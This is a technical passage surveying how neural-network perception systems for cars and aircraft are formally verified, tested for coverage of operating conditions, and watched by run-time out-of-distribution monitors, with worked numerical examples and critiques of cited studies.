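Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the benchmarks were:

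| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Input values | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

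The last row shows that a network's size alone no longer prevents a proof. But some of those 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, and the benchmark's description doesn't state how large the changes may be. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, and no tool proved anything about them. Their weights are restricted to two values, mostly −1 and 1, and the problems allow changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed the easy cases, so the shares in the table don't measure what share of ordinary images a tool could certify.

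Another benchmark better shows what a developer can achieve, since its creator first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network. These networks had been trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of two brightness levels, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was both correct and stable for 66.0% of all the images. At eight levels, or 3% of the brightness range, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 95% right, so the proofs at eight levels come with a large loss of accuracy.

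The tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round at every step, so an image very close to the boundary can get a different answer on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

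### What pixel changes cannot specify

Even a perfect proof tool would need a precise claim to prove. For a car's perception system, the natural claim is that it reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. But no formula defines all images of a pedestrian, a problem called the specification gap.

Boxes around recorded images can't fill it, because a box large enough to include a pedestrian's small movement can also include an image in which she is invisible. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat, with pixel values of 0.2, stands in front of a light wall with values of 0.8. If she moves one pixel to the side, the values along the edges of her coat change by 0.6, or 153 brightness levels. A box with a radius of eight levels doesn't include the new image. A box with a radius of 0.6 does, but it also includes the image in which every coat pixel has the colour of the wall. The correct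 answer for that image may be "no pedestrian", and in that case a classifier that met the claim for the whole box would get it wrong.

Rain, a new pose or a different coat changes many pixels together in the same way. Pixel distances don't describe weather and scene factors like these, so the factors need a separate description.

Engineers can sometimes write the physical change as a formula. MetaRoom, one benchmark in the competition, uses three-dimensional maps of rooms to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves or turns. The winning tool proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 claims and found counterexamples to six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 15 m/s covers in less than a millionth of a second.

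Proofs about recorded images also leave the sampling problem unchanged. The 66.0% above is an average over 10,000 test images, and the next camera frame will almost certainly fall outside all of their boxes. Supporting a claim about frames seen in operation would still require as many independent frames as the 3/n rule specifies, with a successful proof for each.

### Proofs about generated images

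Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the missing formula with a second neural network. Their example is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, guided by a camera on its right wing. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line (p, in metres) and how far its heading is off (θ, in degrees). The controller then sets the steering angle to

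φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The researchers recorded 10,000 images in a flight simulator and trained a generator to produce similar ones. Its four inputs are the aircraft's position, heading, and two numbers for other variation in the images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes these four inputs instead of 128 pixel values.

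They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this until the result stopped changing.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The method could not prove safety when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards. Unlike a proof about small changes to one image, this result covers the whole journey and concerns a property that a pilot would care about.

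The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. All the training images came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also excluded the extreme values of the two extra inputs because the images generated at those values had visible flaws. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications. Katz and colleagues reduced the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, and they replaced the first generator with a smaller network that the tool could handle.

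A poor generator can make a proof easy but worthless. Katz and colleagues trained one generator that produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered a camera passing a dash. To detect such gaps, they calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. The distances were much smaller for the generator they used than for the faulty one, but they weren't zero, and a controller can respond differently to two images that are very close.

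The proof is no longer the difficult part of this example. Nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 problems in a benchmark built on the same four-input network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one harder task, emergency braking with a front camera, as a benchmark that is still open.

Sampling could provide some of the missing evidence about the generator. If 10,000 new, independent images from the runway were all within a distance r of a generated image, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that at most 3 in 10,000 such images are farther than r from every generated image. The proof would then have to cover every image within r of a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggested combining generated images with pixel noise in this way but did not try it.

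## Measuring coverage by operating conditions

Testers can't cover every combination of pixel values, so they usually describe each image by a few named factors, such as weather, light, distance, clothing and occlusion (how much of a person is hidden behind other objects). They then check which values of these factors their test images include. Images of a half-hidden pedestrian at night count as one condition, even if their pixels differ.

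### Full combinations and pairs

Suppose testers choose 12 factors with five values each. This gives 5¹² = 244,140,625 combinations. At one test per second, running them all would take almost eight years.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors appears in at least one test. Twelve factors with five values each form 66 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,650. Each test covers 66 of these, one for each pair of factors, so testers need at least 25 tests.

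With 12 factors, 25 tests are not enough. Every pair of values would have to appear exactly once, so no two tests could share more than one value. Each value would appear in five tests, so a given test would share each of its 12 values with four different tests, or 48 in total, but only 24 others exist. Still, the number needed is small. Among 182 random tests, the expected number of missing pairs is below one, so some set of 182 tests must contain every pair, and a carefully chosen set can be smaller.

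Pairwise testing can miss failures that require three conditions together. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only when they are half hidden and wearing dark clothes at night. The test set may include a half-hidden pedestrian in dark clothes by day, one in dark clothes in full view at night, and a half-hidden one in light clothes at night. The detector passes all three tests, which together cover every pair of these conditions. The 12 factors have 27,500 combinations of three values, and even 50 tests can include at most 11,000 of them.

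In conventional software, many failures depend on only one or two settings, which is a good reason to test settings in pairs. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network that combines thousands of pixel values. One successful test per pair also provides very little evidence about the failure rate.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a coverage measure that lets testers require more images for important conditions. Each value gets a weight, and the number of images required for a pair of values is normally the product of their weights. If night has a weight of 3 and "half hidden" a weight of 4, the test set needs 12 images of half-hidden pedestrians at night. Testers can also write rules that exclude impossible combinations.

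Twenty factors with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values. Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 as the number of combinations of three values, but the correct figure is 1,140 × 27 = 30,780, which is still feasible to check.

A coverage percentage means little unless we know how many factors each combination includes. In one example, three factors with three values each give 27 full combinations, and six data points fall into only three of them. Every value appears at least once, so coverage is 100% for single values, but only 33% for pairs and 11% for full combinations.

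### What regulators and standards require

In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means that no relevant conditions are missing, and representativeness means that the data follow the intended distribution. For evaluating a trained model's performance, EASA expects "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".

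These passages describe "anticipated" ways to comply and are not binding. They come from Issue 2 of the paper, which EASA published in March 2024. A newer version followed in June 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reports that EASA has not yet responded to the comments.

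For road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software. Cheng and colleagues note that it highly recommends dividing inputs into classes when designing tests. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that occur without a fault, for example when a camera works as designed but glare hides a pedestrian. It requires developers to evaluate known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI, including the data for training and testing.

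UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous system. Its examples and checklists focus on cars, but Peleska and colleagues apply it to obstacle detection in driverless freight trains. They propose certifying the rest of the train's control system under existing railway standards. Neither UL 4600 nor the two newer ISO documents sets a fixed percentage of combinations to cover. Developers have to choose and justify both the factors and the level of coverage.

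### A coverage method for aircraft

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to demonstrate the completeness that EASA expects. They apply it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. The method has five steps:

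1. Group related factors. The type and intensity of precipitation, for example, can become one factor. VerticalCAS has only five inputs, so the researchers skipped this step.
2. Identify dependencies between factors. Some follow from physics, and testers must estimate others from data. For VerticalCAS, physics determines how far an aircraft can climb or descend in the time available.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
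4. Divide each factor into intervals, called bins, with smaller bins where small differences matter more for safety. The researchers used bins of equal size for each factor.
5. Check which combinations of bins contain at least one data point, and simulate new encounters for the missing ones.

| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
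| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The researchers then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not come within 100 feet of each other vertically in the remaining time. The intruder flies level in their scenarios, so the greatest relative altitude h that still matters with τ seconds left is

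h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

where 53.3 feet per second is the aircraft's own maximum vertical speed. With six seconds left, this gives 420 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. Together, these rules left 76,416 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues' data from earlier simulations contained 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. They expected low coverage because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The useful result is a list of the 74,415 untested combinations. If they had required the data to cover only every pair of bins for the three remaining inputs, as few as 6,000 data points might have been enough.

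They say that the method preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but it may not. It removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, which assumes that they will continue to do so. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and descending slowly, with 30 seconds left. If the system wrongly advises it to climb, it could reach the intruder's altitude in that time. The encounter is harmless only if the system gives the right advice, and the test should establish whether it does.

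The altitude rule also works only if the intruder stays level. It excludes an encounter with six seconds left and an altitude difference of 600 feet. But in that time, aircraft up to 740 feet apart in altitude could come within 100 feet if both moved towards each other at maximum vertical speed. Stefani and colleagues note that the limit must include both aircraft's vertical speeds if the intruder can climb or descend.

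Most of the reduction comes from using a single bin for the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice, which cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 288. But the previous advice is still an input to the system, so a combination can count as covered after a test with one of its nine possible values, even if the system would fail with another.

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a combination shows only that someone tested it, not that the system behaved correctly. They also describe the study as a proof of concept. It uses no images, and grouping related factors, the step most relevant to a long list of road conditions, remains untested.

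### Filled bins and representative data

A follow-up paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), examined whether data from the team's earlier simulations were representative. It used a wider altitude range of ±2,800 feet. The data filled about 90% of the altitude bins, 64% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical speed and 100% of the time bins. These percentages are much higher than 2.62% because they count each input separately.

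The altitude data were still far from the target distribution. Most altitudes lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was much wider. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that PKL uses, was 1.04, and the paper treats values above 0.5 as a failure. This result depends on the target, a normal distribution that the researchers chose from expert knowledge rather than recorded flights.

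A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same altitude data "good". With p as a bin's target share and q as its observed share, the paper's formula is

V = √(Σ (q − p)²/p)

The published values of V are probably too low. For small differences, the divergence should be about V²/2. For the time input of a related horizontal system, the published V is 0.006, which implies a divergence of about 0.00002, but the paper reports 0.0019. Dividing the sum in V by an extra factor of 99, the number of bins minus one, would explain the mismatch. Without that division, V for altitude would be 1.67 instead of 0.17, and the data would fail on both measures.

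Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. A test set with equal numbers of examples from common and rare conditions is good for finding gaps, but to estimate the error rate in use, testers must reweight its results or keep a separate random sample.

### Coverage measures that use neural networks

Naming factors and labelling every image with them takes a lot of work. Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage automatically.

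Neuron coverage, the oldest of the three measures below, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. It is modelled on code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. A fault in a line of code can't appear until that line runs, but there is no similar reason to expect that activating a neuron once will reveal a wrong answer.

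Neuron coverage can also depend on details unrelated to the quality of the tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, compares two common functions for calculating a neuron's output. With a threshold of zero, a single image gives almost 100% coverage if the function's output is always positive, but much less if the output can be negative, even if the two networks perform equally well. *Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), cites studies showing that unrealistic images can also increase neuron coverage.

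Byun and colleagues instead measure coverage in a latent space learned from the training images. Their Manifold Combination Coverage divides each of d latent dimensions into k intervals, so that each interval contains the same number of training images. The formula is

coverage = number of cells that contain a test image / kᵈ

Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two dimensions and 100 million for eight, of which 10,000 test images can cover at most 0.01%. A small latent space keeps the calculation manageable but may not distinguish conditions that matter. Rare conditions also may not get their own cells when each interval is chosen to contain the same number of training images.

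Dola and colleagues propose Input Distribution Coverage, which first removes test images that look too different from the training data. It then counts combinations of a few latent features at a time, as in pairwise testing. Five features with 20 intervals each produce 3.2 million full combinations but only 4,000 pairwise ones.

For simple images of shapes, five of the six dimensions in the learned space appeared to represent horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth did not vary with the image, so the method can ignore it. Features learned from street scenes may not have such clear meanings. The filter could also remove a real but unusual pedestrian, whom testers would particularly want to include.

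| Measure | What it counts | Evidence that higher coverage finds more faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons activated by at least one test | No consistent link: results vary greatly with the dataset, network and settings |
| Manifold Combination Coverage | Cells of the latent space that contain a test image | About as effective as neuron-based measures, with a better balance of images |
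| Input Distribution Coverage | Combinations of latent features in realistic test images | Positive correlation with the number of test images that cause failures |

Byun and colleagues compared their measure with several neuron-based ones on nine models for handwritten digits, small photographs and driving images. Their measure produced more balanced test sets and was only slightly less effective at revealing failures. Testing images in order of priority markedly improved the test sets built with every measure, so the choice of coverage measure may matter less than which images are tested first.

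The correlation that Dola and colleagues found is more encouraging, but test set size could explain it, because larger sets usually have both higher coverage and more failures. The best evidence would come from comparing test sets of the same size, using realistic failures that testers had not already found by other means.

### Searching for weak spots

Named factors can also show where a detector performs badly. In Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, researchers modified the CARLA driving simulator to record details of every pedestrian along with the images. They trained a network to mark pedestrians in the images, then moved one pedestrian around a scene and measured the overlap between the network's output and the true outline at each position.

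The network generally did better with closer pedestrians, but the results were not symmetric, so distance alone did not explain them. An average over the whole scene would have hidden the positions where the network did worse. The article gives the hypothetical example of a network that has a respectable average overlap of 80% but might consistently do worse on pedestrians with dark skin.

A detector can score low on a group for reasons other than the feature that defines the group. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in full view and 20% of half-hidden ones, regardless of clothing. If 10% of pedestrians in light clothes and 40% of those in dark clothes are half hidden, it misses 3.8% of the light-clothed group and 9.2% of the dark-clothed group. The difference comes from how many pedestrians are half hidden, even though dark clothes appear to be the cause, so adding more dark clothes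 to the training data might not help. Testers can check whether clothing matters by comparing pedestrians who are equally hidden, or by changing only the clothes in a simulator.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If testers check all 1,650 pairs from the earlier example at a 5% significance level, they should expect about 80 false alarms for a detector with no weak spots. Testing the detector on new images of the flagged conditions can show which results are real.

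### Checking synthetic images

Simulators can produce many examples of rare conditions and label them automatically. Cheng and colleagues combined a traffic simulator with image-generating software to test a detector of cars ahead. Their program chose the missing combinations of conditions, and the software produced matching images.

Synthetic images are useful for testing only if the detector responds to them as it would to real ones. Testers can ask people whether the images look real, but people may overlook differences in noise or texture that affect a neural network. Another common check is the Fréchet inception distance, which uses a neural network to extract features from real and generated images, then compares the averages and spread of those features. It assesses whole sets of images, so a set can score well even if some images are unrealistic or lack the condition the testers asked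 for.

A more direct check is to recreate recorded scenes in the simulator and compare the detector's errors. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 real scenes and in 50 of the synthetic copies. The miss rates are identical, but if only three scenes produce a miss in both versions, the overlap is about what chance would produce. The simulator may then give the right average without showing which conditions are dangerous. Even close agreement applies only to the kinds of scenes that testers have compared, and agreement is hardest to check for the rare conditions that make simulation attractive.

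### Different behaviour under the same description

All methods based on named factors assume that a detector behaves similarly on inputs with the same description. This assumption failed for distance in the Lamarr Institute's experiment, where pedestrians at similar distances got different scores. Adding position to the description would help, but another factor could still be missing.

The Tempe crash shows how a missing factor can matter. A list with only weather, light, distance and clothing would put Elaine Herzberg in the same group as a similarly dressed person at the same distance on a crosswalk, even though she was pushing a bicycle and crossing away from a crosswalk. Tests on crosswalks could therefore have covered her group without revealing that Uber's software did not allow for people crossing elsewhere.

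Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian who is pushing something, and they make up 3% of a group. If ten tests each use a pedestrian chosen at random from the group, there is a 74% chance that none of the ten is pushing anything. If the testers always use the same actor with empty hands, they won't find the failure however many tests they run.

Variation within a bin causes similar problems even if the list has the right factors. With a typical camera, a person 1.7 metres tall might appear 102 pixels tall at 20 metres and 68 pixels tall at 30 metres. If the detector needs at least 80 pixels, it fails beyond 25.5 metres. A successful test at 21 metres would count as covering the bin from 20 to 30 metres, although the detector fails in almost half of it. Smaller bins would help here, but they would not rule out failures, which can occur on images that differ only slightly from a correctly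 classified one.

Peleska and colleagues instead divide the possible images into classes by analysing the trained network's calculations, then estimate the remaining error probability with random tests. These classes reflect how the network processes an image, so they may separate images that a person would describe in the same way. But testers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining, and would also need enough real images to estimate how often each class occurs.

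Testers can check whether their descriptions omit an important factor by running many tests for the same combination. If a detector finds only 90 of 100 pedestrians with the same description, something outside the description probably affects the result. If the ten missed pedestrians all have umbrellas, for example, testers can add what people are carrying as a factor. With five values, this thirteenth factor would increase the number of full combinations from 244 million to 1.2 billion, but the number of pairs only from 1,650 to 1,950. Pairwise testing therefore lets testers add a known factor with little extra work. If nobody in the test images has an umbrella, testers can't learn from these tests that the factor is missing.

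## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

A car may encounter a pedestrian with an umbrella even if no test image contained one. A run-time monitor is software that checks the perception system's inputs or outputs while the car is driving. If an input seems too different from the training data, the monitor raises an alarm, and the car can slow down, rely on another sensor or stop. Recognizing such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It covers new kinds of object and familiar objects in new conditions, such as fog.

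Most monitors calculate an anomaly score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A common measure of their quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest monitor relies on the classifier's confidence and rejects an image if even the most probable class has a low probability. This fails when the classifier is confident but wrong. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 monitoring methods on medical images. One of its classifiers recognises instruments in videos of gall bladder surgery. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images of robotic instruments absent from its training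 data, so a monitor based on confidence would have rejected the familiar images first.

Other monitors use features, the numbers that a network calculates in its inner layers. They measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by the usual spread in that direction. If the directions are independent, it is

D = √(Σ ((f_k − μ_k)/σ_k)²)

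where f_k is the input's value for feature k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation in the training data. A shift of 3 counts as 3 if the standard deviation is 1, but only as 0.5 if it is 6. The monitor can therefore overlook a large change in a feature that already varied a lot in training.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier for skin lesions, which are mostly reddish. A monitor using the Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting red ink marks on the skin than black ones. Across 40 methods, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the marks differed in colour from the lesions, while confidence-based methods lost 1.5. Missing these marks matters because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 points and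 purple ink by 20.

A monitor can also compare the outputs of several networks or sensors, or of repeated runs of one network with some of its units switched off, and treat disagreement as a warning. It gives no warning if all the outputs contain the same mistake, and a disagreement between a camera and a lidar doesn't show which of them is wrong.

Monitors can also compare successive outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes one that checks for objects that disappear or change class. In Tempe, Uber's software first changed Elaine Herzberg's classification 0.4 seconds after detecting her, so such a monitor could have raised an alarm about five seconds before impact. It would not detect an error that stays the same from frame to frame.

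Gutbrod and colleagues' averages for unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones show how much the choice of signal matters:

| Signal | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed, with false alarms on 5% of familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the most probable class | 53% | 92% |
| Disagreement when units are switched off | 53% | 92% |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 79% | 51% |
| Distance, all layers combined | 96% | 12% |

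A monitor that guessed would miss 95%, so the first two are almost useless here. The last result is probably too optimistic, because that method used examples of the unfamiliar images to set each layer's weight. The method also did much worse on tissue images from the same scanner as the training data, where only the type of cell was new.

The best signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the kind of image. *SABRE* (2026) found that a model's confidence was among the best signals on everyday photographs but no better than chance on tissue images. A hospital therefore can't choose a monitor by its results on everyday photographs.

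### Why high density does not mean familiar

Another approach is to estimate the probability density of familiar images and reject any image with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate the density of any image, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

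The researchers report density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model gave a typical house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A monitor that rejected low densities would have rejected CIFAR-10 images, such as horses and trucks, before house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

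Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Glow and attributed the effect partly to differences in variance between the datasets. For example, suppose an image has 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, which is a uniform grey image. But a random image is typically about σ√n = √3,072 ≈ 55 away from that point. The density at that distance is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times lower than at the centre, but the region between 53 and 58 away, called the typical set, has so much more volume that it contains nearly all samples.

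Suppose an unfamiliar source produces images with half the contrast, so the standard deviation is 0.5. These images lie about 28 from the centre, where familiar images almost never occur, yet their density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than that of familiar images. If the model had been trained on the low-contrast images instead, the high-contrast ones would have a lower density, which matches the one-way result for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

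A monitor could reject images with unusually high densities as well as those with unusually low ones. This would catch the low-contrast images, but not an unfamiliar image whose density is normal.

### Results on driving images

Density works better when the monitor estimates it from a few hundred well-chosen features instead of millions of pixel values. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, obtained such features from foundation models, networks trained on large and varied image collections. The familiar images were street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The table compares their best monitor with two older methods, one based on the network's internal gradients and one on how evenly its output spreads probability over the classes. It shows the share of unfamiliar images missed when 5% of familiar images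 cause false alarms:

| Unfamiliar images | Density of 768 features | Gradients | Spread of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 43% | 88% |
| Objects inserted by software | 2% | 94% | 86% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 6% | 90% |
| Synthetic rain | 2% | 0% | 86% |

The new monitor is clearly better overall, but it missed 35% of images with real rain. The synthetic images show drops on the lens, which probably makes them easier to recognise. A developer who tested the monitor only on synthetic rain would greatly overestimate how well it works in real rain.

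Researchers call the share in this table FPR95, but the name has two meanings. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar, uses the name for the share of familiar points that cause false alarms when the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. An FPR95 of 16% can therefore mean that the monitor misses 16% of unfamiliar inputs or that it raises false alarms on 16% of familiar ones.

### Rare events and false alarms

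Benchmarks can make a false-alarm rate of 5% look acceptable because they contain so many unfamiliar images. One of Anthony and colleagues' tests used 8,964 unfamiliar images and 6,316 familiar ones. On the road, unfamiliar frames may be very rare.

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames with false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. A million frames then include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also raises 49,995 false alarms among the other 999,900 frames. The probability that an alarm is correct is

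95 / (95 + 49,995) = 0.0019, or about 0.2%

At ten frames per second, the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car that braked for each one would be unusable. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 frames, which is still one false alarm every 18 minutes.

Driving benchmarks can also miss false alarms. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that some common benchmarks score only the road area, so they don't count alarms elsewhere in the image.

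Combining frames can greatly reduce false responses. If the car responds only to five alarms in a row, and false alarms are independent, it responds to a false alarm about once every 90 hours. The monitor then has a 77% chance of detecting an unfamiliar object that is visible for only five frames, and a much higher chance if the object stays in view for longer. Waiting for the fifth alarm delays the response by at least 0.4 seconds after the first, and in that time a car travels 6 metres at 15 m/s or 12 metres at 30 m/s. Responding to any four alarms in five frames raises the chance of detecting the briefly visible object from 77% to 98%, but also raises false responses to about one per hour.

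False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though, because a wet road or an unusual building stays in view for many frames. If each false alarm has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the monitor produces about 180 separate runs of false alarms per hour. Even if the system waits for five alarms in a row before responding, about 118 of these runs are long enough to trigger a response. Testers need long recordings to find out how false alarms cluster. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, had to evaluate monitors on single images because he had no access to suitable public datasets of image sequences.

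### Accepting fewer inputs to reduce risk

A lower alarm threshold makes the monitor reject more inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. Suppose a perception system gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong. If the monitor rejects 100 inputs, including 40 of the errors, coverage is 90% and risk falls from 5% to 1.1% (10 of 900). If it rejects 300, including 45 of the errors, coverage is 70% and risk is 0.7% (5 of 700). Rejecting inputs at random would lower coverage but leave risk at 5% on average.

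Engineers can use this trade-off to check a monitor against a safety requirement. They find the threshold at which the risk is low enough, then check whether the remaining coverage is still useful. Henriksson illustrates this with a network that classifies every pixel in street images, defining risk as one minus the IoU between the network's output and the labels. The network failed an example requirement of 95% IoU on its own, but met it when the monitor rejected enough pixels to reduce coverage to 62%. It could not reach 98% at any threshold, so if that were the requirement, developers would have to improve the network, restrict the conditions of use or change the requirement.

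These figures come from the training images, so results on new images would probably be worse. Coverage also counts every pixel equally, so it doesn't show whether the rejected 38% is mostly distant buildings or includes every pedestrian.

Keser and colleagues tested how much their monitor helps networks trained on Cityscapes when they process street scenes from India. The monitor could distinguish Indian scenes from Cityscapes almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting how badly one of the networks would do on each image. When the monitor rejected the least familiar three-quarters of the images, that network's average IoU rose only from 43.6% to 49.4%.

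### What a monitor can learn from familiar data

Fang (2024) proves in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that OOD detection is not learnable in some scenarios, a limit that applies to every method. The proof uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, is very likely to get close to the best possible result on any of the distributions under consideration.

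Suppose two cities have the same familiar frames, 1% of which contain glare. In the first city, unfamiliar objects never appear in glare, so the best monitor accepts frames with glare. In the second, unfamiliar objects appear only in glare, so the best monitor may have to reject those frames. A monitor trained only on familiar frames will follow the same rule in both cities, so it can't be the best monitor for both if the second city requires rejecting frames with glare.

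The problem in this example disappears if familiar and unfamiliar frames never look alike. Fang also notes that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of training data needed may differ from case to case. Uniform learnability requires one amount to be enough for all cases. Under the non-uniform definition, a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be may therefore not know how much data is enough.

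### Measuring the monitor's own misses

Testers can measure how often a monitor misses unfamiliar inputs only for the kinds of input that someone has thought of. The result depends heavily on which kinds they use. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents a new set of unfamiliar images. One of the strongest classifiers had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on older test sets but 65.0% on the new one. No combination of the 21 monitoring methods and the classifiers got below 64.4% on the new set.

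Test sets can also be very small. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists a best FPR95 of 2.11% on RoadAnomaly, a set of only 60 street images with unexpected objects. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that handled all 60 correctly could still fail on one such image in 20. Test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images also sometimes include familiar ones. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a copy of an ImageNet validation image in a test set that was meant to be very different from ImageNet.

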